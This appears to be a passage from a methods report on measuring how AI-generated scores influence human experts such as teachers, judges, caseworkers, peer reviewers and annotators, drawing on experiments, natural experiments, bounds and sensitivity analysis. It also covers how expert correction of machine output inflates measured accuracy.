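Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 in one version, where the student had four correct answers, and 2 in the other, where the student had one. The experiment randomised which version each teacher saw and whether the 5 supposedly came from a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave their own mark.

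| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague" | "AI grader" | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 was too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 was too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The interval for the lenient case includes 0.30, so that result alone doesn't show that the label has no effect there. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the difference between the two cases is statistically significant when they are analysed together.

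This is an effect of the label, not a presence or value effect. Every teacher saw a 5, so none marked the work unaided or saw a different number for the same work. The two versions of the work differ in quality but have the same machine rating, whereas measuring a value effect requires changing the rating while keeping the work the same.

A rough estimate of the influence requires strong assumptions. If every teacher would have given the fair mark unaided, and all their errors were towards the 5, then an average error of 1.38 out of a possible 3 means that teachers moved 46% of the way to a colleague's harsh mark, compared with 53% for the AI's. The corresponding figures for the lenient marks are 64% and 60%. But many teachers may be reluctant to give anyone a 2, whatever mark they see first, which would inflate the lenient figures. A third group that saw no mark would have shown how teachers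 mark unaided.

Goulas and colleagues explain the harsh result mainly by saying that teachers left the AI's mark alone because they thought the AI was competent. Their evidence for this is weak. They asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their own marks, so the answers may partly be justifications for a decision already made. They also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

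Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and then a diagnostic signal. They randomly labelled the signal as either an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test, and it was equally accurate under both labels. The physicians made decisions before and after seeing the signal, so researchers can also measure how much each physician's decisions changed.

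No real student received a mark in the Greek experiment. With real applicants, a wrong rating could deprive someone of a grant or a university place. Lee and colleagues considered it unethical to show officers a deliberately less favourable score, so they chose two defensible models. Model 2 had still been slightly more accurate in earlier tests, but its training data was older, so it was unclear whether this would last. Lee and colleagues also concede that the design had real consequences for applicants whose displayed score was the lower of the two.

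The experiment measures the size of that consequence. If the true effect is zero, the lower score harmed nobody, but if it is at the top of the interval, about 75 of the roughly 7,150 applicants who received the lower score lost a place they would have had with the higher one. A researcher can't promise in advance that an experiment on influence will be harmless without assuming that there is no influence.

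A funder can avoid most of the problem by having extra experts rate real proposals outside the official process, as the assessors do in the Spanish innovation agency's shadow experiment. This setting is less realistic, since experts may read less carefully when no grant depends on their rating. Warning experts beforehand that some machine ratings are wrong is more honest but may make them unusually suspicious of all the ratings. If they find out only afterwards, they may distrust the genuine ratings in the next round.

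### Experts who learn from the machine

Experts who see the AI system's scores for earlier proposals may learn how it scores and rate the same way even when its score is hidden. If the score is randomly shown or hidden for each proposal, the ratings experts give without seeing it may therefore differ from those they would have given without AI.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that depend on an expert's history. They define them for outcomes such as patients' health, but the same comparisons work for ratings. Take again the expert who gradually learns from the AI system to score small laboratories too low:

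| Effect | Screens compared, on the latest proposal | Invented change in her rating of a small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Score shown for the first time, against never shown | −0.2 |
| Habituation | Score always shown, against shown for the first time | −0.4 |
| Global | Score always shown, against never shown | −0.6 |
| Skilling | Score shown until now and then hidden, against never shown | −0.5 |

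The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, adopting the system lowers her ratings of small laboratories by 0.6 points. But suppose the funder shows and hides scores at random for the same expert, and she picks up the habit just as fully. Her ratings would be 0.6 points too low with the score and 0.5 points too low without it, so the trial would measure an effect of 0.1 points.

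Other kinds of learning distort the result differently. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising decision by decision gives biased estimates when people become more deferential over time, grow tired of alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn which recommendations to trust.

Their remedy is to randomise experts instead of proposals. Some experts always see the score and some never do. Others start seeing it at staggered times, and a last group begins with the score and loses it at staggered times. Comparing experts who have just started seeing the score with those who have never seen it gives the immediate effect, and comparing experts who have just lost it with those who have never seen it gives the skilling effect. This design is less precise because experts differ in how strict they are, so a trial with 40 experts can produce an uncertain answer even if they rate thousands of proposals.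 If the funder wants only the global effect, always showing the score to half the experts and never to the rest can be more efficient.

In Dane County the same judge decided cases with and without the printout, so what the judge learned from the printouts could have affected decisions made without them. Imai and colleagues tested whether decisions on one hearing day depended on how many cases had come with a printout on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71). But in their simulations, the test reliably detected a carry-over only if going from no printouts to all printouts on the previous hearing day multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test also covered only the previous hearing day, so it could miss habits that build up over months.

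Carry-over distorts comparisons between a higher and a lower score less. An expert who has become harsh on small laboratories is harsh whichever score she sees, so the habit cancels out. Changes in her trust in the system don't cancel out, because an expert who has already noticed several absurd errors will respond less to the next score. A study that deliberately includes many wrong ratings may therefore underestimate the influence of a system whose ratings are usually reasonable.

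### Discussion between experts

Experts on the same panel can pass a machine rating on to one another. Suppose one reviewer sees an AI score of 8 and raises her rating from 6 to 7, while her colleague sees no score and enters a 6. They talk, and both settle on 6.5. Comparing their final ratings gives an effect of zero, even though the AI score moved both of them by half a point.

The funder can prevent this by recording individual ratings before any discussion. If it wants to know how the score affects the panel's verdict, it should show or hide the score for everyone assessing a given proposal, then compare proposals with and without the score. Lee and colleagues displayed only one score for each application, so officers could not see different scores for the same application, and they report that officers did not discuss which scores they had been assigned. A panel's general view of the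 AI can still carry over from one proposal to the next. If it does, the funder has to randomise whole panels.

### Too few disagreements

Only items whose available ratings differ provide evidence about a value effect. The admissions experiment had 14,305 such items, but so few applicants were admitted that it could not distinguish a 10% relative increase from no effect. It would have needed about 69,000 such items to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42 percentage points.

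Numerical ratings carry more information than rare yes-or-no decisions, but a funder has far fewer proposals than a university has applicants. Suppose experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, two AI systems disagree by one point on 30% of proposals, and seeing the higher score raises an expert's rating by 0.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, a study would need about 1,400 proposals on which the systems disagree, and so about 4,650 proposals in total if each gets one expert rating. At 600 proposals a year, roughly what la Caixa's health programme receives, that would take nearly eight years.

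Using several reviewers per proposal shortens the experiment, as does randomising separately which machine rating each reviewer sees, provided reviewers give their own ratings before they talk to each other. The analyst can then compare reviewers who read the same proposal but saw different machine ratings, which removes differences in proposal quality, a large source of variation in ratings. The funder could also choose two models that disagree more, but the easiest way to do that is to use a worse model, and then the two ratings are no longer equally defensible.

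## Estimating influence without control over the ratings

Many funders won't let an analyst randomise what experts see. The analyst can still estimate influence if something unrelated to quality has already changed what they see, such as a software fault, a cut-off, a launch date or a rule about who may use AI. Statisticians call this source of variation an **instrument** if it changes the machine rating an expert sees, or the expert's use of the machine, and affects the expert's rating in no other way. Without randomisation, the analyst has to defend that assumption with evidence about the particular case.

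### A fault in a child-protection tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn the report down. The county later found that a fault had distorted some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown. Their data run from January 2015 to December 2017 and cover 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice.

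When reports had the same displayed score but different correct scores, workers could tell them apart despite the fault. Among reports displayed as 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. This shows that workers had good information of their own, but it doesn't measure how much the displayed score influenced them, because a worker can respond to both the facts of a case and the number on the screen.

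Measuring influence requires comparing reports that have the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The researchers take this to suggest that underestimated scores had no effect on workers' decisions about these reports.

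That is hard to reconcile with their before-and-after figures. Before the tool existed, workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, and the rise began in the month of the launch. If the score and the label caused the rise, the investigation rate for reports that lost both because of the fault should have stayed closer to 58%. Perhaps the tool changed workers' general habits, for instance by making them read families' records more closely. Or perhaps the fault mostly affected reports that workers would have investigated more often anyway.

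The cause of the fault makes the second explanation plausible. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, which could distort scores only for families that had a history. Among reports with the same correct score, the largest errors would have occurred where most of the risk came from the missing records. Workers could still read those records in the county's data system. If they gave past child-welfare cases special weight, their own judgement would have led to more investigations in the same cases where the displayed scores led to fewer, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

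De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't check how often workers investigated the same kinds of report before the tool existed, because they had no way to reproduce the fault on older reports. Some recalculated scores also used later information, such as a revised view of who the perpetrator was, which an investigation may itself have uncovered. The researchers expect this to matter less than the zeros.

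The repair of the fault might provide a cleaner test. Families with identical records would have been scored too low before the repair and correctly after it. If the low scores had influenced workers, investigations of such families should have risen after the repair, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

Arithmetic mistakes are less likely than missing records to depend on the facts of a case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied the effect of mistakes that people had made in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. According to Albright's summary of the study in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), recommendations that were wrongly high or low changed the sentences that judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges tended to discount mistakes that made the recommendation too harsh.

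### Cut-offs

Suppose the funder's AI system calculates scores to two decimal places but displays whole numbers. A proposal scoring 6.49 appears as a 6 and one scoring 6.51 as a 7, although they hardly differ in quality. The analyst can fit one line to the expert ratings of proposals just below 6.5 and another to those just above. If the lower line reaches 6.1 at the cut-off and the upper line starts at 6.5, one extra displayed point raises expert ratings by 0.4. This method, called **regression discontinuity**, assumes that everything else affecting the expert rating changes smoothly at the cut-off.

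A hospital study illustrates the usual tests of that assumption. At Stanford Hospital, software calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each patient's risk of getting worse, and at 65 it told the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and run through a checklist. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, found that emergencies such as transfers to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the cut-off than the trend below it predicted (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). They checked three things:

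- **Bunching.** If staff could nudge scores over the line, unusually many patients would sit on one side of it. They found no sign of this.
- **Balance.** Age and other illnesses showed no jump at 65.
- **A placebo.** They repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without showing them to staff. The estimated jump was 2.7 points in the other direction (−3.7 to 9.1), so a spurious drop as large as 10.4 points is unlikely.

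The main result is still fragile, because its interval contains zero when the analysis includes patients more than 9 points from the cut-off. It is also about patient outcomes, so it can't show how the alert changed anyone's assessment of the patients. A funder's placebo would be a round in which the system logged its scores without showing them to experts.

Albright's study is closer to the funder's question, but it failed one of these checks. Kentucky officials scored arrested people from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason.

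After the law took effect, release without money bail jumped by 12.7 percentage points at the line between high and moderate risk, from a base of 16%. The label also changed at that line, from "high" to "moderate", and the defendants on either side differed. About 60% of those just on the high side had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 40% just on the moderate side. Both differences existed before the law, when judges heard the labels but received no recommendation, and the jump then was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier jump leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

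The law also began requiring officials to tell judges the risk level, so some of the 6.2 points may come from judges hearing the label for the first time. Albright estimated how many by using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Line | Jump before the law (points) | Jump after the law (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 7.9 | 9.9 |
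| Moderate to high | 6.5 | 12.7 |

The first row suggests that judges had used the label in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9). If L is the label's effect at the moderate–high line, the recommendation's effect is 6.2 − 0.2L. L can't be negative if a "high" label never makes judges more lenient. It can't exceed 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1, because a larger effect would have produced a bigger jump before the law than the one observed. So the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points.

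That range is narrower than the evidence warrants. It ignores sampling error, and the figures from before the law rest on less than three months of cases. If judges had used the label in only half of cases, the lower end would fall to about zero. Albright has other evidence, though, from people arrested for minor offences with no risk factors, about whom the label "low" gave judges little new information. Lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 points relative to high-risk cases.

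An effect measured at a cut-off applies only to cases near it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A study of a mid-range cut-off in that setting could therefore find no influence even if extreme scores influenced the caseworkers.

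### Launch dates

The simplest use of a launch date is to compare cases just before it with cases just after. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, did this for defendants booked around the adoption of a risk score, and found more release without financial bond and less detention. This comparison attributes to the score the effects of anything else that changed on the same date. Liu and colleagues point out that risk tools often arrive with wider reforms. The Kentucky law that introduced the bail recommendation also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This changed the mix of people coming before judges, so Albright had to drop those offences from the data.

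If the funder introduces the display in one programme at a time, the analyst can use difference in differences to subtract changes that affect all programmes. Suppose engineering experts get the display in 2025 and medical experts in 2026, and the AI system has logged scores for both throughout. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of expert scores within a point of the AI score rises from 40% to 52% in engineering and from 42% to 47% in medicine. The rise of 5 percentage points in medicine can't come from the display, so subtracting it from the 12-point rise in engineering leaves an effect of 7 percentage points.

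The comparison assumes that agreement in engineering would also have risen by 5 points without the display. Checking whether agreement in the two programmes moved together in earlier years is a useful test, but it can't detect another change made at the same time as the display, such as a new scoring guide or a training day for engineering reviewers.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how much experts' responses to an AI tool can change during a staggered launch. Eight sites of a hospital system adopted a tool for spotting blood clots in the lungs between August 2019 and July 2022. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, and about 12% by the second. Either growing deference or experts learning that the flags are usually right would produce this pattern.

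Other things were changing too. The pandemic began a few months after the three largest sites adopted the tool. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before adoption to 75% after, and the average radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The developer also kept improving the interface. Rejections also fell among emergency scans alone, so the shift towards emergencies doesn't explain the trend, but the other changes might.

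The study also doesn't report how often radiologists would have agreed with the AI before their site adopted it, which is the figure that matters most for estimating influence. The developer supplied AI findings only for scans made after adoption, but running the tool on older scans would provide that figure. The overall rate of clot diagnoses barely changed (10.1% before, 10.3% after), but that doesn't rule out influence, since the AI may have changed which patients got the diagnosis. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues present these results as descriptive and plan to use the staggered launch for causal estimates later.

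Analysts will have to be careful about which programmes they compare. Suppose the medical experts get the display in 2026, and it raises their agreement with the AI by 12 points. In the same year, the engineering experts, who already have the display, become more deferential, and their agreement rises by 5 points. An analyst who uses engineering as the comparison group will subtract those 5 points and report an effect of 7. Comparing new adopters only with programmes that have not yet adopted the display avoids this mistake, but no such programmes remain once the last one adopts.

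### Rules about who may use AI

A rule can change how many experts use AI without determining whether any particular expert does. In a child-protection field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), workers could choose whether to look up a risk score. The researchers asked them to write down the score, or "No Score" if none was available, which provided some record of who had looked.

The machine learning conference ICML ran a much larger experiment in 2026. It banned some reviewers from using language models and enforced the ban with watermarked PDFs, which caught some of them breaking it. Other reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report two randomised comparisons in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

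In the first comparison, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 1,686 of them to the ban. On a scale from 1 to 6, papers under the ban had a mean score of 3.31 and the others 3.32. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. In the second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 on average (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071).

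These figures give the effect of the policy, which differs from the effect of using a language model because many reviewers did not follow their policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 8.5% of those with permission said they had not.

The random assignment can serve as an instrument for use. Some reviewers would use a model under either policy and some under neither, and if the policy affects scores only through use, their scores are the same whichever policy they get. The whole difference in mean scores must then come from reviewers who use a model when allowed and abstain when forbidden. So

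difference in mean scores = share of such reviewers × average effect of use on their scores

If nobody uses a model only when it is forbidden, that share equals the difference in use between the policies, 91.5% − 22.5% = 69 percentage points. Dividing 0.01 by 0.69 gives about 0.014 points on the six-point scale.

The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst measures use. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classified 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. Using this gap of about 15 points makes the estimate 0.01/0.152, or 0.07, which is nearly five times as large as before. This gap isn't quite right either, because the 52.2% covers some papers whose authors had asked for the ban. The table also gives the gaps between groups that the organisers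 formed at random. Its intervals are too narrow because they treat each gap as exactly known.

| Comparison | Measure of use | Gap in use (points) | Effect of use on score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Survey | 69.0 | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| Papers | Detector, all papers | 15.2 | 0.07 | −0.18 to 0.31 |
| Papers | Detector, randomised papers | 21.8 | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Reviewers | Survey | 69.0 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
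| Reviewers | Detector, randomised reviewers | 12.8 | 0.02 | −0.52 to 0.55 |

The estimates are all small, but their intervals differ greatly in width. The comparison of reviewers rules out an average effect much above a tenth of a point with the survey's figures, but the same scores are consistent with an effect of half a point with the detector's figures.

The survey and the detector are both poor measures of AI use. Only 1,311 of nearly 18,000 reviewers answered the survey, and the organisers left out those they had caught breaking the ban. The survey gap also includes respondents who had chosen their policy. The detector may flag a review that a person wrote and a model only polished, and it will miss a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a verdict and then writes the review herself. The hidden instructions in the PDFs, an even narrower measure, flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban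 and 2.9% of those with permission. Dividing by that gap would give an absurd effect of 0.7 points.

The survey gap is also too wide for the comparison of papers, because papers under the permissive policy could have reviewers who were under the ban. Judging by the review counts that Kim and colleagues report, only about six in ten reviews of these papers came from reviewers with permission. That reduces the gap to about 41 points and raises the estimate to 0.02.

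The policy may also have affected scores in ways other than by changing whether reviewers used a model. A reviewer under the ban might read more carefully because she has no model to help her, or become harsher because she is short of time. The data can't rule this out. The estimate also doesn't cover reviewers who broke the ban, who may be the most inclined to rely on a model's opinion.

### What the near-zero average leaves open

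AI verdicts may have changed ICML reviewers' individual scores without changing the mean, since increases and decreases can cancel out. Kim and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of papers' scores under the two policies and found no significant difference, which makes a general drift towards the middle or the extremes less likely. But this comparison can't detect papers swapping scores, since raising one paper from 3 to 4 and lowering another from 4 to 3 leaves the distribution unchanged.

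The experiment also wasn't designed to vary exposure to AI verdicts. The permissive policy forbade reviewers to ask for them, and most reported uses were innocuous. Among all reviewers who used a model, 73.8% had it edit their own text and 66.5% used it to understand the paper. Among reviewers with permission, 14.8% said they had used a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy forbade. If verdicts changed only those reviewers' scores, averaging them with the scores of reviewers who only had a model edit their text would make the measured effect several times smaller. One respondent admitted that a model had sometimes swayed their final judgement.

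The detector found more AI text where the organisers allowed it, so reviewers did not entirely ignore the policies. The experiment did not record M, but the organisers could approximate it by running a few widely used models on the randomised papers. If AI verdicts influenced reviewers, the scores of reviewers allowed to use AI should follow the models' scores more closely than the scores of those forbidden to, even if the two groups have the same mean score.

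### Bounds

An analyst may have no fault, cut-off, launch date or rule to work with. She can then calculate the range of effects that the records allow. Suppose the AI system rates half of the items high and half low, and experts who see those ratings approve 80% of the first half and 30% of the second. The naive estimate of influence is 50 percentage points. The true effect is the approval rate if every item displayed a high rating, minus the rate if every item displayed a low one. Each of those rates is half known:

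- With a high rating on every item, experts approve 80% of the half that really was high. They might approve anywhere from none to all of the other half. The overall rate lies between 40% and 90%.
- With a low rating on every item, experts approve 30% of the half that really was low, and again anywhere from none to all of the other half. The overall rate lies between 15% and 65%.

The effect could therefore be anywhere from 40 − 65 = −25 points to 90 − 15 = 75 points. For a yes-or-no decision and two possible ratings, a range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many items the funder has. The economist Charles Manski, who developed bounds of this kind, showed how adding assumptions one at a time narrows them, so readers can stop at the last assumption they believe.

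| Assumptions, each added to those above | Range of the effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −25 to +75 |
| A higher displayed rating never turns an approval into a rejection | 0 to +75 |
| With the same rating on display, experts would approve items the AI really rated high at least as often as the rest | 0 to +50 |
| Blind experts approve 70% of the high items and 40% of the low ones, and hiding a rating has an effect between those of showing a high and a low one | +10 to +50 |

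The assumption in the second row fails if some experts distrust the system enough to do the opposite of what it recommends. The assumption in the third row makes the naive estimate an upper limit. It is reasonable if the AI system's ratings track quality, but not if they reward something experts dislike, such as formulaic polish.

Only the last row gives a range that excludes zero, and it needs new data. Blind experts would approve 70% of the high items, so showing a low rating instead of the high one must cut approval from 80% to 70% or less, an effect of at least 10 points. Likewise, showing a high rating on the low items must raise approval from 30% to at least 40%. The blind ratings have to come from comparable experts and items. All these ranges also need to be wider to allow for sampling error.

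### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds allow for hidden causes of any strength. Sensitivity analysis starts from the regression estimate and asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to erase it. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020), summarise the answer in a single number, the **robustness value**. If r is the correlation between the machine and expert ratings after accounting for the recorded controls, the robustness value x is the solution of

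x²/(1 − x) = r²/(1 − r²)

For a correlation of 0.5 and no controls, x is 0.43. A hidden cause would reduce the estimate to zero if it explained 43% of the variation in machine ratings and 43% of the variation in expert ratings that the machine ratings leave unexplained, but not if it explained less than 43% of both. A cause that explains less than 43% of one can still reduce the estimate to zero if it explains enough of the other.

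The independent panel from the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5 without any influence. Quality explains 50% of the variation in the machine ratings and 33% of the variation in the expert ratings that the machine ratings leave unexplained, which is exactly enough to reduce the estimated influence to zero. The deferential panel, which the AI did influence, has the same correlation and therefore the same robustness value, so an analyst can't use that value to tell the panels apart. The value narrows the dispute to how strongly quality and shared cues connect the two ratings, which the analyst still has to judge from other evidence.

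Analysts usually judge whether a hidden cause could be strong enough by comparing it with a recorded one. Suppose the length of a proposal explains 2% of the variation in each rating, and a hidden cause would have to be more than twenty times as strong as length. Quality could plausibly be that strong, even though the ratio sounds impossibly large, because quality is what both raters are trying to assess.

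Ratings made without any exposure are a more credible benchmark. In the British grant data, the correlation was 0.19 between the best model and individual reviewers, and 0.24 between reviewers. If a single common cause produced both correlations, it would explain about 24% of the variation in a reviewer's scores and 15% of the variation in the model's (0.19²/0.24). Quality and shared cues of that strength can produce a correlation of 0.19 without influence, but they can't produce a correlation of 0.5.

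That benchmark may be too low for a funder whose AI system learned from past ratings by the funder's own experts. The benchmark should therefore come from the same system and the same kind of proposal, rated by experts who could not see the system's scores. An analyst who has those ratings can compare them directly with ratings by experts who saw the scores, and has little need for the robustness value.

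## When experts correct machine output and then become its yardstick

Developers test a rating system by comparing its output with reference labels, the answers they treat as correct. Writing those labels from scratch is slow, so developers often ask experts to correct the machine's output and then score the machine against the corrected version. This test is circular because any wrong label the expert leaves in place counts as correct, and the machine's influence on the expert then looks like accuracy.

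Suppose the funder's AI system sorts 1,000 proposals into ethics categories and gets 800 right. Experts check its labels and fix half of the 200 mistakes. The corrected labels match the AI's on 900 proposals, so the system appears 90% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. Its score rises with each mistake the experts miss, so if they had fixed only 20, it would have appeared 98% accurate.

The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* identifies two forms of this problem in medical research. Incorporation bias arises when the test under evaluation is part of the reference standard. Diagnostic review bias arises when the person interpreting the reference standard knows the test's result, since a positive result may lead her to search harder for disease. In one study the review describes, researchers judged how well scans detected malfunctioning brain shunts by comparing them with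 doctors' decisions to operate, but the scans could have influenced those decisions.

A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a more direct case. The study compared radiologists with commercial AI software, and its "ground truth" was the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI together. If four radiologists had split evenly, the AI's vote would have decided the ground truth, and the AI would automatically have been scored as correct.

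### Two parsers and three reference sets

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found a way to measure the inflation. They studied parsers, programs that identify the word each word in a sentence depends on, called its head, and the grammatical relation between the two. In "you need help", "help" depends on "need" as its object. A parser's labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which both the head and the relation match the reference labels.

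The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, and two parsers, Turbo and RBG, that were about equally accurate but often gave different labels. Five students with months of experience did the labelling. For each sentence, the researchers randomly chose one student to label it from scratch and another to correct that student's labels. A third student corrected Turbo's output and a fourth corrected RBG's. The students making corrections did not know whether the labels came from a person or a program. This produced three reference sets:

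| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a person's labels | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers tie on the human set, but each clearly wins on the set made by correcting its own output. Someone comparing them could therefore have decided the winner by choosing which parser's output to correct.

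Turbo scores 6.87 points higher on the Turbo-based set than on the human one. RBG also gains 2.81 points, although the students who made that set never saw RBG's output. So both parsers share 2.81 points of the gain, and the other 4.06 are specific to Turbo, whose output the students saw. Berzak and colleagues instead compare Turbo's scores on the two parser-based sets, which gives 2.13 shared points and 4.74 specific ones.

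The specific part is influence, because the sentences were the same and the parsers' outputs were assigned to students at random. The shared part is harder to interpret. Both parsers were trained on the same labelled sentences, so they may have made the same errors, which the students then accepted. Alternatively, both parsers may have been right where the human labels were wrong.

The human set isn't free of influence either. Students who corrected another student's work left 94.81% of the labels unchanged, while two students who separately labelled newspaper sentences from scratch agreed on only 88.32%. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to defer to a colleague's labels too. The human set is still a fair test of the parsers, because nobody who worked on it had seen either parser's output for those sentences.

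### Which labels were better

A fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, ranked the competing labels wherever the reference sets differed, again without knowing their source. For cases in which a student had accepted a parser's label that differed from the human set, the table gives the percentage in which the fifth student preferred the human label, so 50% means no preference. The parsers' software also labelled each word's part of speech.

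| Source of the accepted label | Part of speech | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo only | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| RBG only | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Both parsers | 52% | 58% | 52% |

Labels from only one parser were clearly worse than the human ones. When both parsers agreed on a label, it was about as good as a human one for parts of speech and relations, and somewhat worse for heads.

This suggests that much of the shared gain comes from shared correctness. Scoring against the human set had penalized both parsers for many answers that a blind judge liked just as much as the human ones. Most of the labels behind the specific gain were inferior ones that the students had left uncorrected. The result for heads suggests that the parsers also made some of the same mistakes.

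Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people review labels where several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. Recent evidence on language models fits this idea. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with one another. Agreement among models therefore helps identify texts that people also find easy. But if the models tend to share wrong answers, as language models often do, their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between Turbo and RBG was.

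### Suggestions from a language model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the same kind of circularity on a more subjective task. They preregistered their hypotheses and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. In the main part of the study, workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, while others saw no suggestions.

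Workers who had not seen GPT-4's labels chose 40% of them by majority vote, compared with 81% to 87% for workers who had seen them, depending on how the screen presented the labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the shift. Workers assigned the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without the suggestions and 19 with them. An analyst using the assisted labels would have concluded that this reason for getting vaccinated was as common as wanting to get back to normal, although it was rare in the unassisted labels.

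The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, the measure of overlap that Petrova and Burden used. It combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the machine's labels that are also in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the machine found. Suppose a machine applies a theme to 20 excerpts, the reference set applies it to 10, and they have 6 in common. Precision is 6/20, recall is 6/10, and

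F1 = 2 × 6/(20 + 10) = 0.40

If people see the machine's labels and now apply the theme to 18 excerpts, 16 of which the machine also gave that theme, F1 rises to 2 × 16/(20 + 18) = 0.84 even though the machine's labels haven't changed.

In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The largest increase, from 0.20 to 0.76, was for the theme "health education and support". For Llama, a model from Meta, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions instead.

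A majority vote did not remove the influence, because all five workers saw the same suggestions. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

Schroeder and colleagues do not report how GPT-4 scored against the labels of workers who saw Llama's suggestions, so their results can't be split the way the parsers' results can. Some of the gain would probably be shared, because the two models' labels matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than either matched the unassisted workers' labels. The models may have been right and the workers careless, or both models may have applied the themes in a way that people don't. The study had no expert answer key to settle this, and the unassisted workers often disagreed with each other. Specialists might resist the suggestions more than online workers did.

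### The mistakes that reviewers miss

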